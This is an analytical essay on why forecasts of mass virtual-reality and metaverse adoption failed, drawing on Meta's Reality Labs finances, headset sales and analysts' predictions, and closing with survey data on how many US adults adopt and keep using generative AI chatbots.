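Zuckerberg made his second prediction when he renamed the company. In Meta's *Founder’s Letter, 2021* (2021), he hoped that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce. He described it as "an embodied internet where you're in the experience, not just looking at it", but he also expected people to join from phones and computers, which would show it to them on a screen. Blockworks' *Facebook CEO* reports that he told investors the same month that the project would not be profitable "anytime in the near future", so the losses that followed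 are not in themselves a failed forecast.

Zuckerberg's deadline for the metaverse to reach a billion people is 2031. If 20 million people use headsets regularly today, which is probably a generous estimate, that number would have to more than double every year for five years to reach a billion. If people who use the metaverse on phones also count, his forecast could come true without any more headset sales.

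### Three forecasts, three definitions

Within eight months of the renaming, Gartner (2022), the bank Citi and the consulting firm McKinsey (2022) had all published forecasts:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What counts as the metaverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2022 | By 2026, 25% of people spend at least an hour a day there and 30% of organizations have products ready for it | A single shared virtual space, open to any device from tablets to headsets |
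| Citi, March 2022 | By 2030, a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion and about 5 billion users | Worlds that people reach by computer, console or phone as well as by headset |
| McKinsey, June 2022 | Up to $5 trillion in value by 2030 | Loosely, "the next iteration of the internet" |

Citi's user forecast depended heavily on how it defined the metaverse. Ronit Ghose, who co-wrote the report, said the metaverse could have up to five billion users if phone users counted and one billion if only owners of VR and AR devices did, according to FinTech Futures' *Citi GPS Report* (2022). Citi chose the broader definition. Its dollar figure was a "total addressable market", meaning the sales companies could compete for, which may be far more than they ever make.

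Citi thought streaming the metaverse would probably require computing more than 1,000 times as efficient as in 2022. Meeting its forecast date would have required about ten doublings in under eight years, at least twice the historical pace of improvement in chips. The date therefore looked early even by Citi's own estimate.

McKinsey expected e-commerce to supply $2.6 trillion of its forecast total and gaming only $125 billion, although games were the only thing consumers had bought headsets for in significant numbers. The forecast therefore rested mostly on shopping, learning and advertising, which people already did on flat screens. McKinsey's *Meet the metaverse* (2022) defined the metaverse so loosely that it might include an ordinary online shop with a 3D view of its products.

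### Scoring Gartner's forecast

Gartner forecast that by 2026 a quarter of the world's population, about 2.1 billion people, would spend an hour a day in the metaverse. On a strict reading nobody does, because the single shared environment that Gartner described does not exist.

The forecast was still wrong if headset use counts toward it. According to Ball's and Omdia's combined figures, at most about 66 million headsets shipped from 2016 to 2025. Even if a different person used each one for an hour every day, those users would make up 0.8 percent of the world's population.

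Gartner's forecast allowed any device, so the fairest reading includes 3D worlds on phones and consoles. Roblox, one of the largest, reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. The forecast would have required about fourteen platforms of that size, with no users in common. Ordinary social media is big enough, since Meta (2026) reported that 3.6 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in June 2026. But counting social media would mean calling Instagram the metaverse, much as Gartner's 2007 forecast came close to true only when Facebook counted as a "second life".

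Gartner's advice was again better than its headline. It warned firms against investing heavily in any particular metaverse because it was too early to know which would last. Its other prediction, that 30 percent of organizations would have products "ready for metaverse", is impossible to score because Gartner never defined "ready".

### What Meta sold and what it lost

Meta has published separate accounts for Reality Labs since 2021, with earlier years for comparison:

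| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.4 billion | $4.1 billion |

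The first three rows are from Meta (2022), the next two from Meta's results for 2023, and the rows for 2024 and 2025 from Meta (2026). The half-year figures are from Meta's second-quarter release. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) gives the exact third-quarter figures, $443 million of revenue and a loss of $4.13 billion. Meta's finance chief blamed the 6 percent fall in revenue on weaker Quest sales, which growth in smart glasses only partly offset.

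From January 2021 to September 2026, Reality Labs lost $89.7 billion on revenue of $12.0 billion. *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributed the loss up to that point to the metaverse in its May 2026 headline. The amount is right, but Reality Labs also develops smart glasses and AR, and Meta does not report their costs separately from those of VR. The metaverse's share is therefore smaller, though nobody outside Meta can tell by how much.

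Revenue was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, even though Meta had started selling popular smart glasses in between, so headset revenue must have fallen. AllMind AI estimated that the Quest brought in $2.9 billion in 2024, but Meta reported only $2.1 billion for the whole division. The estimate may reflect what shoppers paid in stores, not what Meta received. If so, Goldman Sachs's forecast for headset revenue was even further off when judged by manufacturers' income.

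The Quest 2 nevertheless sold well for a VR headset. According to Ball, its 20 million sales by early 2023 were broadly comparable to those of the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series X, which came out at about the same time. But PlayStation 5 owners were averaging 50 hours a month on their consoles in March 2022, and Ball found little sign that Quest owners used their headsets nearly as much. If all VR headsets together had 5 million monthly users, at least three-quarters of the Quest 2s sold were idle in a typical month.

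The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. The article drew on internal documents and put the number of monthly visitors to Horizon Worlds, Meta's own virtual world, at under 200,000. Meta had been aiming for 500,000 by the end of the year, and Second Life still had about a million. Most visitors to Horizon Worlds did not return after their first month.

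Horizon Worlds was then open only to headset owners in a few countries, so it could still grow beyond 200,000. Meta opened it to phones and web browsers in 2023. In early 2026 the company separated Horizon Worlds, its main attempt at a metaverse, from the headset business to concentrate almost entirely on phones.

### The missing friends

The network-effect explanation is strongest for games and social worlds, because people use them with others. Ball estimated that people owned 25 to 30 million VR headsets in early 2023, compared with about 350 million consoles and gaming PCs. If the true number of headsets was 28 million and every owner also had a console or gaming PC, then 8 percent of players owned a headset. If ownership were spread at random, the chance that three particular friends all had one would be 0.08³, or roughly 1 in 2,000. All three could play *Fortnite*, which runs on almost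 every gaming device.

The odds are better for real groups of friends. Players can choose whom to play with, and even if ownership were random, someone with 20 gaming friends would have about a 21 percent chance that at least three of them own headsets. Ownership also clusters among friends, because they tend to have similar tastes and incomes, and because people buy a headset after trying a friend's or agree to buy together. If each friend of a headset owner had a 30 percent chance of owning one, three particular friends would all have one 2.7 percent of the time, about fifty times the figure for random ownership.

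Some headsets go unused, however, which lowers the estimate. If we count 5 million monthly users instead of 28 million owners, the share of players falls to 1.4 percent. If those users were spread at random, the chance that three friends all use a headset would be about three in a million.

A small example shows how this could stop a good product from spreading. Suppose four friends each rate a VR game at 10 points and a console game at 6, and each gets 5 more points for every friend playing on the same device. If all four are on consoles, each gets 21 points, and anyone who moves to VR alone gets 10. If one friend has already moved, the next gets 15 by following and 16 by staying. Following is worth it only once two have moved, when it gives 20 points and staying gives 11. All four would be happiest in VR, with 25 points each, but nobody wants to go first because the first to move would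 lose points.

A subsidy can solve this problem, because once it has moved two of the friends, the others will follow and none of them will want to go back. But this works only if they prefer the VR game itself. If they rated it at 5, each of the four would get 20 points in VR and 21 on consoles. A subsidy could still move them, but once it ended they would be better off returning together.

### Why developers stayed away

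A game that costs $50 million to make and earns its developer $30 a copy has to sell about 1.7 million copies to break even. One in every 210 owners of a console or gaming PC would have to buy it, compared with one in 17 headset owners. If only 5 million people use their headsets, one in three of them would have to buy it. Smaller games can succeed, and Ball noted that a few VR titles had made more than $100 million. But he reported that the largest developers were mostly choosing not to make VR games, partly because headset owners did most of their playing and spending on other devices.

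The market was also split between models. Ball doubted that the more advanced Quest Pro had even 5 percent as many users as the Quest 2. Most developers therefore made games that ran on both, which gave buyers less reason to pay for the Quest Pro.

Existing hits often could not be adapted to VR. *Fortnite* shows the player's character from behind, which would make people feel sick in a headset, and its matches have up to 100 players, while VR games of the same type could support about two dozen. *Gran Turismo* adapts well because the player sits in a car and sees few other drivers. So weak chips and motion sickness caused some of the software shortage, and that part would have remained even if more people had owned headsets.

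In 2020 Valve, the company behind Steam, tested whether a shortage of good software was holding VR back by releasing *Half-Life: Alyx*, a VR-only game in one of the most admired series in gaming. Critics loved it, but in Ball's view it did not bring many gamers to VR. One game is a limited test, since a player who finishes it needs another, but the result suggests that one excellent game was not enough reason to own a headset, at least at 2020 prices.

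### What the subsidies achieved

Meta subsidized buyers, developers and its own social world. Zuckerberg promised in his 2021 letter to sell headsets "at cost or subsidized", and Ball estimated that Meta lost $100 to $200 on each Quest 2, or about $3 billion in total. Facebook had committed $500 million to VR content by late 2016 and later bought studios. Ball explained that a studio could invest more aggressively under Meta's ownership because a game could recoup part of its cost by selling headsets. Meta could also recruit from Facebook, which 2.9 billion people used each month at the end of 2021.

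The $3 billion spent on cheap headsets is about an eighth of what Reality Labs lost in 2021 and 2022. Ball's account suggests that much of the rest went to developing screens, optics, chips and software. Meta therefore paid far less to attract users than the total loss suggests, and a defender of the network-effect explanation could argue that it never paid enough.

Cheap headsets sold, but growth did not become easier as the number of owners rose. Quest 2 sales fell in its second year, while sales of the consoles that had also launched in 2020 were still increasing. Meta had raised the price by $100 that August, which accounts for some of the fall, but a product that had started to spread by itself should have kept selling well at the higher price. The comparison is harsh on Meta, because earlier PlayStations had sold nearly half a billion units and buyers and developers took the new consoles'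 success for granted. But Meta's bigger problem was that too few buyers kept using their headsets.

The best defense of Meta's bet is that VR never reached critical mass. Zuckerberg had set the threshold at 50 million to 100 million headsets seven years before the company's renaming, so he didn't choose it afterwards to excuse the result. In early 2023, VR was at about half the lower figure, and the outcome might have been different at 60 million. Still, later Quest buyers had many more people to play with than the first ones did, which should have improved retention. Meta said that the Quest 3 kept more of its users than earlier models, but it was also a better headset, so the larger number of players may not be the reason.

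VRChat and Rec Room, two social worlds that began in VR, offer another test. Both later let anyone with a suitable computer join without a headset, which largely solved the problem of headset owners not finding their friends there.

Ball estimated that up to 90 percent of regular users still joined without a headset. Headsets made up only about 7 percent of all headsets, consoles and gaming PCs, so if 10 percent of regular users joined by headset, headset owners were more likely than average to be there. The estimate therefore does not show that headset owners prefer flat screens. It is more informative about the users who joined without a headset. Ball thought both worlds were better in VR, and these users already had friends inside, but most had either not paid $400 for a headset or had bought one and stopped using it.

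### What is left for demand

Ball, who believes in the long-term future of VR, strongly preferred presenting in VR to presenting on Zoom. But he rarely found it worth persuading others to join, because they saw only a few small benefits. This could be a network effect, since a meeting needs everyone to join. It could equally be weak demand, since the people he invited already had someone to meet in VR and still were not impressed.

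He also described the headset as most buyers' fourth or fifth computer, whereas a smartphone was the first computer for most people in the world. Cheap hardware and more friends in VR do little to solve this demand problem, because spending an evening in VR has to be better than spending it with everything else in the house.

Part of the weakness was in the product. John Carmack, for years the chief technology officer of Oculus, complained in 2022 that Quest sessions often ended "in frustration", with slow apps and glitches. Some Meta staff needed 20 minutes and several restarts to join the company's annual event in VR that year. People who gave up on the Quest might have liked a better product, though the first buyers should have been the most forgiving of its flaws.

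In October 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta would now release VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", such as the 100-gram Meta VR Glasses due in 2027, and would slow its VR spending to put AI first. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* reported that Reality Labs had closed studios and made several rounds of layoffs that year. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. If Quest use holds steady over the next few years as Meta's support shrinks and no new models appear, that would be good evidence that VR has a lasting audience of its own. A fall would be harder to interpret, because sales had weakened before Meta cut back.

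### What did grow

Businesses found uses for VR that did not require a user's friends to own headsets. Ball listed industrial design, film production, factory work and safety training for dangerous workplaces such as oil rigs. Surgeons at Johns Hopkins began using AR headsets to operate on patients, and one compared it to driving with GPS. In each case the employer buys the headset, one person can use it alone, and the benefit is clear enough to justify wearing a device that might be uncomfortable after an hour. These uses grew, but the headset market still shrank, and no one has reported sales from them large enough to reverse the decline.

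Smart glasses grew much faster, and by IDC's figures manufacturers shipped more than twice as many pairs of glasses as headsets in 2025. Meta does not publish its revenue from glasses, but they were the part of Reality Labs, its metaverse division, that was still growing in late 2026. They were the division's most successful product, although they have no virtual world and almost nothing to do with a 3D internet. They look like ordinary glasses, which many people would buy anyway, and they take photos, play music and answer questions whether or not anyone else owns a pair.

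## Which explanations the virtual reality record supports

Smart glasses have sold well without a virtual world, and Roblox and Fortnite drew huge audiences without headsets. The combination of headset and virtual world has failed for thirty years. Each of the five cases at least partly removed a different obstacle to it, so together they are better evidence about why it failed than any one alone.

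| Case | Obstacle lifted | What happened next | Gains support | Loses support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR and the 3D web, 1990s | Cost of access (arcades) and the need for a headset (VRML) | Arcade machines stayed few, and no 3D web product caught on even after home computers improved | Compute for headsets, demand for the 3D web | None clearly |
| Virtual worlds, 2007 to 2013 | Weak home computers and headset discomfort | Registrations nearly quadrupled, but active users stayed near 1 million | Demand | Compute, ergonomic |
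| Headset sales, 2016 to 2025 | High prices and much of the shortage of computing power | Manufacturers shipped 4 to 6 million headsets in 2025 instead of 125 million | Demand | Compute |
| Headset comfort, 2016 to 2025 | Cables, blurred pictures and some sickness, but not weight | Use rose modestly, in sessions of about half an hour | Ergonomic, in part | Compute |
| Meta's metaverse, 2021 to 2026 | Part of the shortage of users and software, through subsidies | More than half of Quests were out of use within six months, and sales fell | Demand | Network effects, in part |

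The record weakens the compute explanation most. That explanation fits the 1990s well, when lag made people ill and chips could not draw a convincing room. But ordinary computers could run Second Life in 2007, and a $300 headset could run good games by the early 2020s, and neither reached a mass audience. The ergonomic explanation remains plausible because nobody has yet sold households a light, affordable headset. Network effects also remain a possible explanation, since Meta's subsidies never brought the number of headsets up to Zuckerberg's threshold of 50 million.

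Four of the five rows support the demand explanation, but mostly by elimination, which is weak evidence because companies only partly removed the other obstacles. The last three rows also cover many of the same headsets in the same years, so a single cause, such as weight, could explain much of the results in all three. The table therefore contains fewer than five independent tests.

The way people use 3D worlds is more direct evidence. Ball reported that 90 percent of Roblox use was on phones and tablets, where players' fingers cover part of the screen. That suggests strong demand for shared 3D worlds, even with a cramped view, and much weaker demand for what a headset adds at the price of a headset.

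### How weak demand creates other obstacles

The four explanations are hard to separate because each obstacle can produce the others. If owners get bored and stop using their headsets, their friends have fewer people to play with. Developers sell fewer games, so they make fewer. Manufacturers then have less reason to invest in lighter hardware, as Meta's decision to slow its VR spending shows.

Suppose 100 people give up VR because it bores them, and every ten departures lead three more people to leave because their friends have gone or new games have dried up. Those later departures cause more in the same proportion, so about 143 people leave in total, or 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3). In a survey of everyone who left, 43 people, or 30 percent, would truthfully blame missing friends or software, though none of them would have left if the first 100 had stayed. A subsidy for games might win back the 43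 for a while without doing anything for the other 100.

The same arithmetic applies if the first 100 leave because of nausea, so people's stated reasons for quitting cannot show which obstacle came first. For a social product, the distinction between weak demand and missing users also depends partly on how the terms are defined. Solo uses are more informative. A person can watch a film, exercise or play *Half-Life: Alyx* alone, so if owners abandon those activities too, missing friends are not the reason.

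In *My Prodigal Brainchild*, Neal Stephenson describes another attempt to fix the software shortage. Stephenson, who coined the word "metaverse" in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, later worked for the AR headset company Magic Leap. The company paid senior developers decent salaries for years to create original experiences, but ordinary people still did not want the device. This only partly tests network effects, because Magic Leap had software but lacked users. Stephenson also points out that headset software often stops working when the manufacturer shuts down its servers, which wipes out years of developers' work. Each failed headset therefore makes developers more reluctant to build for the next one.

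### Deep and narrow

In *The VR winter*, published in May 2020, the technology analyst Benedict Evans set out the case for weak demand. He called smartphones broad and universal, and games consoles "deep and narrow" because they absorb the people who love them but most people never buy one. He estimated that 150 to 200 million consoles were in use, compared with 1.5 billion PCs and 4 billion smartphones. He thought VR was even deeper and narrower, and expected it to become a subset of the console business unless somebody found content that was neither deep nor narrow.

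His argument also explains why demonstrations mislead. Someone who tried a modern console in 1980 would have been amazed and rightly thought it part of the future, but could still have been badly wrong about how many people would want one. Almost everyone who forecast mass use of VR had worn a headset that impressed them, but they learned little from it about the size of the market.

Defenders of VR often reply that the iPhone and the first aircraft were primitive too. Evans answered that the next steps for both were clear. The first iPhone lacked 3G and an app store, but Apple could add both. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Engineers knew how to make a headset lighter, but nobody could describe the steps that would take VR beyond games. The weakness in this answer is that people do not always know in advance what a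 technology will be used for. Evans recalled investors asking what the "killer app" for 3G phones would be, and it turned out to be having the internet in your pocket.

Four years later, Evans's *The VR winter continues* cited a Deloitte survey from the United Kingdom in which about 20 percent of headset owners used their headset every day. Those daily users were 2 percent of the people surveyed, while perhaps 16 percent used a games console daily. The figures imply that about one person in ten owned a headset, so low use was a much bigger problem than low ownership. Even the 2 percent looks high, because it would mean about a million daily users among British adults alone, and a year earlier Ball had estimated only low single-digit millions of monthly users worldwide. People probably overstate how often they use a device they bought.

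Birchtree's *VR is hovering* argues that smartphones have distorted people's idea of how big a successful product has to be. The latest PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo Switch had sold a combined 230 million units, and few would call them failures. This is a fair defense of VR as a business, but not of the forecasts, because Zuckerberg and Goldman Sachs themselves chose to compare VR with phones and desktop computers.

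Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of the internet, argued in *Wired* in 2021 that the virtual reality industry's main problem was lack of demand. He calls the mistake of trying to fix weak demand with better supply the "Field of Dreams Fallacy", after a baseball film and the slogan popularly associated with it, "If you build it, they will come." In *Liner Notes*, he traces the idea to Americans Elect, a $35 million attempt to create a centrist party online for the 2012 US election. Few voters wanted such a party, but the project's supporters decided it was ahead of its time.

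Karpf found the same mistake in the uses companies proposed for VR. Virtual meetings might feel slightly better than video calls, but few people wanted meetings to take up more of their attention. A virtual trip to the Grand Canyon leaves out most of what people want from a vacation, including going somewhere.

Karpf was too generous about the hardware when he wrote that companies had basically solved VR's technical problems and that headsets were now light and affordable. The Quest 2 was affordable, but at 500 grams it was no lighter than the Rift of 2016. His remark that swinging a virtual sword soon gets tiring fits the ergonomic explanation just as well as his own.

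To his credit, Karpf made a prediction that could fail. He called Meta's spending a test of his skepticism, and wrote that the metaverse would either become real within five years or prove a huge, costly mistake. Karpf recalls that Rony Abovitz, the founder of Magic Leap, bet him dinner that it would arrive by then. In 2026 Karpf judged that he had won, though he cautioned that the comparison with generative AI is inexact.

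### The pandemic as a test

In the spring of 2020, governments told much of the world to stay at home. Millions of people suddenly wanted to see friends, colleagues and new places without leaving the house, as VR companies had long offered. Evans concluded that VR should have taken off then, but video calls boomed and VR did not.

The pandemic was an unfair test of headsets for social uses. Almost everyone already owned a phone or laptop with a camera, so a family could start a video call the same evening, whereas meeting in VR required each person to buy a headset. Video calling had itself been unpopular for decades, as *Timing Technology* notes, until the pandemic gave people a strong reason to use it. Network effects and weak demand could therefore each explain the difference between the two products in 2020.

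Evans also wrote a few months before the Quest 2 went on sale. Headset shipments peaked in 2021, so the pandemic probably did help VR, but later than the period he examined. The period after people could go out again is a better test. Roblox's daily users were still growing at 18 percent a year at the end of 2022, according to Ball, and had roughly doubled since late 2019. Headset shipments fell, and many headsets bought during the pandemic went unused.

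The pandemic lockdowns were close to the best case for solo uses of VR, because people had spare time and little to do outside the house. Owners could exercise or play alone without needing friends who had headsets. So many of them stopped anyway that it is good evidence of weak demand, although the headsets were also heavy enough to tire people, which may also have led them to stop.

### What the believers have right

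Ball expects AR glasses to replace most personal computers and televisions eventually, though he thinks the hardware is late. He compares their development to that of the mobile phone. An engineer made the first call from a mobile handset in 1973, the first smartphone appeared in 1992, and Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Smartphone ownership reached half of Americans in 2014 and half the world in 2020. If headsets follow a similar timetable, one disappointing decade is little evidence against Ball's forecast.

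He gives good reasons why well-informed people were too optimistic. Smartphones had spread so fast that their successor seemed close, and companies wanted a platform that Apple and Google did not control. Nobody in 2010 knew how sharp and fast a screen had to be to prevent nausea, because finding out required building prototypes. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, predicted in 2016 that VR would fit into sunglasses within five to seven years. By late 2022 Sweeney thought an AR device able to replace the smartphone might need new science and could be 10 or 30 years away.

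Ball also suggests that a new technology needs a generation to grow up with it, some of whom then start companies. Zuckerberg, who grew up with the internet of the 1990s, founded Facebook at 19. Children now spend hours a day in 3D worlds, so they may build something that adults today cannot imagine. But they use those worlds on phones and tablets, and Ball notes that they do not seem to mind being unable to look around by moving their heads. He accepts that VR might never be mainstream and might mainly serve as research for AR.

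Conversation is the best candidate for a use of VR that is broad enough. In a virtual room, each voice comes from the speaker's direction, so a group can split into two conversations and merge again, which an ordinary video call does not allow. People can also face each other. One enthusiast for social VR cited these advantages in a 2022 essay to argue that most social activity would take place in VR by 2030, but later dropped the date from the essay's title.

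When asked to be precise, the enthusiast gave a 96 percent chance that more than half of all voice conversation in rich countries would go through VR by the end of 2030. A skeptic offered to pay $1,000 if the forecast came true, in return for $10,000 if it failed. At a 96 percent chance, the enthusiast would gain an average of 0.96 × $1,000 − 0.04 × $10,000, or $560, by taking the bet. The enthusiast was at first willing, but backed out after deciding that they were less confident than 96 percent and that their belief applied to fewer places than they had stated.

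The arguments mostly compared VR with video calls, but the forecast was about all conversation. Most talk is between people who live, study or work in the same building, and they have little reason to put on a headset. Even if VR had replaced every video call, the forecast would probably have failed.

Believers in VR are right that the fate of one product does not determine whether the technology succeeds. When Meta announced in early 2026 that Horizon Worlds would become phone-only, commentators declared VR dead. *VR abides* called them wrong. Meta also partly reversed the decision within days or weeks, saying that existing VR worlds would stay open, according to CX Network's *Sun goes down on Meta’s Horizon Worlds*. Most early visitors abandoned Horizon Worlds, but that is poor evidence about VR's use in surgery or flight simulators.

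### "That isn't proper VR"

Evans complained that he often heard people explain away disappointing results by saying "that isn't proper VR". He compared them to the Marxists whom the philosopher Karl Popper criticized for responding to a failed prediction by saying that the historical conditions were not yet right. Popper held that a scientific claim has to rule something out. If every disappointing headset is dismissed as not proper VR, no sales figure can be evidence against VR.

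HTC used a version of this defense around 2018, when analysts reported falling shipments. In a reply published by TechPowerUp, the company blamed phone holders such as Google Cardboard, which had disappointed their users, and said that demand for premium headsets was growing. HTC was right about phone holders, which Samsung and Google abandoned in 2019. But shipments of better headsets also fell after 2021, so poor products were not what had kept virtual reality from reaching a mass market.

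Changing the date can protect a forecast in the same way as changing the product. Every's *What I Got Wrong About VR* (2024) retracted a series of columns that had called Apple's Vision Pro the future of consumer electronics and argued that it did not need a killer app. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would sell fewer than 500,000 of the headsets in the first year. The columnist admitted to being wrong "on the timing, at least", which left open the possibility that the original claim was right. Ball's January 2020 forecast, quoted in *The Metaverse Fever Dream*, was that the metaverse was likely to produce trillions in value. The quoted passage gives no date, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong in any particular year.

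Popper's objection does not apply to dated forecasts. Goldman predicted 125 million headsets in 2025, and an excellent headset in 2035 would not make that prediction true. The defence "That isn't proper VR" protects only the claim that VR will catch on eventually. Time can weaken that claim without refuting it, but does so more slowly when the expected date is vaguer. Suppose somebody in 1990 gave VR an even chance of ever reaching a mass audience, and spread that chance equally over the next five decades. After three decades without success, they should have lowered it to about 29 percent. If they had spread it over ten decades, it would still be 41 percent.

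Believers can make the claim refutable by defining "proper" now and treating any stricter definition adopted later as a new forecast. They could use Ball's minimum for a VR breakthrough, which includes an 8K display and a weight under 500 grams. Once a headset meets all of it, researchers should count how many buyers still use it every week a year later for anything besides games. They should separately count uses that don't depend on friends, such as films, exercise and solo office work. If most buyers have stopped even those, neither poor hardware nor a lack of friends in VR is a good explanation, and the claim has failed for that definition of VR.

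Evans's view also needs a test that could prove it wrong, because a skeptic can dismiss every success as a niche. He predicted that VR without broader content would stay a subset of the console market. He would be wrong if a survey like Deloitte's found more daily users of headsets than of consoles, or if most regular headset users did not use them for games. Both are easy to measure, and neither is close to happening.

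### Choosing a case because it failed

VR is a famous example of a failed forecast, which limits what we can learn from it about forecasts in general. Someone looking for a famous failure would find one whether 30 percent or 90 percent of mass-adoption forecasts failed, so finding one is not evidence of how often they fail. The VR cases can still help explain why these particular forecasts failed.

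Optimists select examples in the opposite direction. *Timing Technology* lists companies that succeeded where earlier ones had failed, such as Dropbox, which entered a market with a dozen file-sharing services that hardly anyone used. *Dumb iPhone predictions* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) looked back at people who had dismissed the phone. It appeared in October 2008, when Apple had just shipped its ten-millionth iPhone of the year. Such a list leaves out everyone who correctly dismissed a product that has since been forgotten.

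To estimate how often forecasts fail, a researcher has to choose them without knowing which came true. Dan Luu, a software engineer, came close by taking Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and grading those whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. He rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, while Kurzweil's supporters had claimed 86 percent. Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

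Most of the wrong forecasts Luu describes were too optimistic, because the futurists assumed that exponential progress would continue and overstated the evidence to fit that assumption. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the US figure was about 0.2 years. He predicted that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year, then kept postponing that date by more than a year for each year that passed. Forecasters have postponed the headset boom in much the same way.

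Most of the people who did better in Luu's comparison knew their field in depth, but Luu chose them from memory, so they may not be typical. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent mainly by making cautious predictions and betting against rash ones. Karpf's correct prediction about the metaverse also deserves less credit, because it is usually safe to predict that a grand plan will fail.

Luu's scores can't be used as a failure rate for market forecasts, because the futurists became well known partly by making bold predictions, and many of those predictions were about what technology would do. But the scores do suggest that forecasts based on a grand vision of the future tend to be too high.

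Forecasts can also be far too low. In the best-known example, the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* presents this as a forecast of US subscribers, of whom there turned out to be 109 million, about 120 times as many. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, says the forecast covered the whole world. If so, the error was even larger, since the OECD counted 293 million subscribers by June 1999. Neither account identifies the original report, and they disagree about what it covered, so the exact size of the error is unknown.

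There is better evidence that the industry and its regulator underestimated mobile phones. FEE's *We Could Have Had Cell Phones 40 Years Earlier* (2017) describes how AT&T asked in 1947 to develop cellular service. The Federal Communications Commission refused, and treated mobile phones as a niche service well into the 1980s. AT&T also came to believe that they would add little to its sales. FEE campaigns for free markets and puts most of the blame on regulators, but it also describes how broadcasters and Motorola lobbied against the new networks. Service began in October 1983 and reached a million US subscribers in less than four years, according to RCR Wireless. If the McKinsey forecast was for the United States, subscriptions passed it about thirteen years early.

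Mobile phones also had premature enthusiasts. In 1945 a senior US regulator told the *Saturday Evening Post* that millions of people would soon be using "handie-talkies". He was right about the demand but about four decades too early, partly because his agency held the technology back.

According to *So What?*, McKinsey based its low forecast on bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high prices. These problems were real, but engineers and competition later reduced them. VR forecasters made the opposite error. They expected engineers to fix the headsets' faults, which the engineers largely did, but wrongly assumed that buyers would follow.

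People's behavior while the products were still poor was a useful clue for both mobile phones and virtual reality, though two technologies are too few to establish a rule. In 1976 AT&T's mobile network in New York could serve only 545 subscribers. The equipment could fill the trunk of a car and the service was extremely expensive, yet there was a long waiting list. Meta sold the Quest 2 below cost, and most owners stopped using it.

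## Chatbots: forecasts of use and revenue

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022. It was free to try, ran on phones and computers people already owned, and was useful even to someone whose friends had never heard of it. Headset makers had spent years and billions of dollars trying to make headsets cheaper and more comfortable and to get users' friends to join, problems that ChatGPT did not have.

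OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and more than a billion people now use some form of AI. Probably fewer than 20 million people regularly use a headset. But a fast start is little evidence that people will keep using a product. Second Life, like ChatGPT, was free and needed no headset, and most people who tried it left, so it is more useful to know whether people come back.

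### How many people return

The best independent figures cover the United States. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming regularly ask a nationally representative online sample of adults aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Most of the numbers below come from their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and its companion, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

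| Share using generative AI | August 2024 | November 2024 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, for any purpose | 44.6% | 46.3% | 55.9% | 61.8% |
| Adults, outside work | 36% | 40% | 50% | – |
| Workers, for their job | 33.3% | 31.0% | 40.7% | 45.2% |
| Workers, for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 26.3% | 35.2% | 39.2% |

The figures for use outside work come from SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* and Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The middle two figures for past-week use also come from Allen, and the others come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

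Adoption of generative AI has not slowed. The share of adults using it rose by 7.2 percentage points between August 2024 and May 2025, and by 7.2 points again between August 2025 and May 2026. Because fewer non-users remained in the second period, the same net gain was 16 percent of them, up from 13 percent. A Bass curve has this pattern while imitation is still getting stronger. The ceiling on American users is also less uncertain than it was for headsets, because well over half of adults already use generative AI. It is much harder to predict how heavily each of them will use it and what anyone will pay.

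Early adopters are usually the keenest users, so it is a good sign that newer users of generative AI seem to be about as regular. In November 2024, 85 percent of workers who used it for their jobs had done so in the past week, and in May 2026, 87 percent had. By Allen's figures, 12 percent of all workers used it daily in November 2025. They made up 29 percent of those who used it at work, the same proportion as a year earlier.

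These ratios don't measure retention, because the survey asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", so anyone who tried it and gave up is not counted. But the survey rules out losses as large as Second Life's, which kept about a tenth of its newcomers. If generative AI had kept only that share, about 72 percent of American adults would have had to start using it in the nine months after August 2024 to produce the growth that followed, but only 55 percent were not already using it.

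Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey that put daily use at 8 percent of workers. *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), a report for a technology trade association, found that 17 percent of all US adults used generative AI every day, up from 12 percent eight months earlier. Wagener's figure is higher partly because it includes use at home.

Most workers who use generative AI spend less than an hour on it each workday. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reported that in late 2024, about 32 percent of workers who had used generative AI in the previous month used it for an hour or more each workday, 47 percent for 15 to 59 minutes, and the rest for less. The average VR session on Steam is similar, at about half an hour. Chatbots differ from VR mainly because many more people use them and return the next week.

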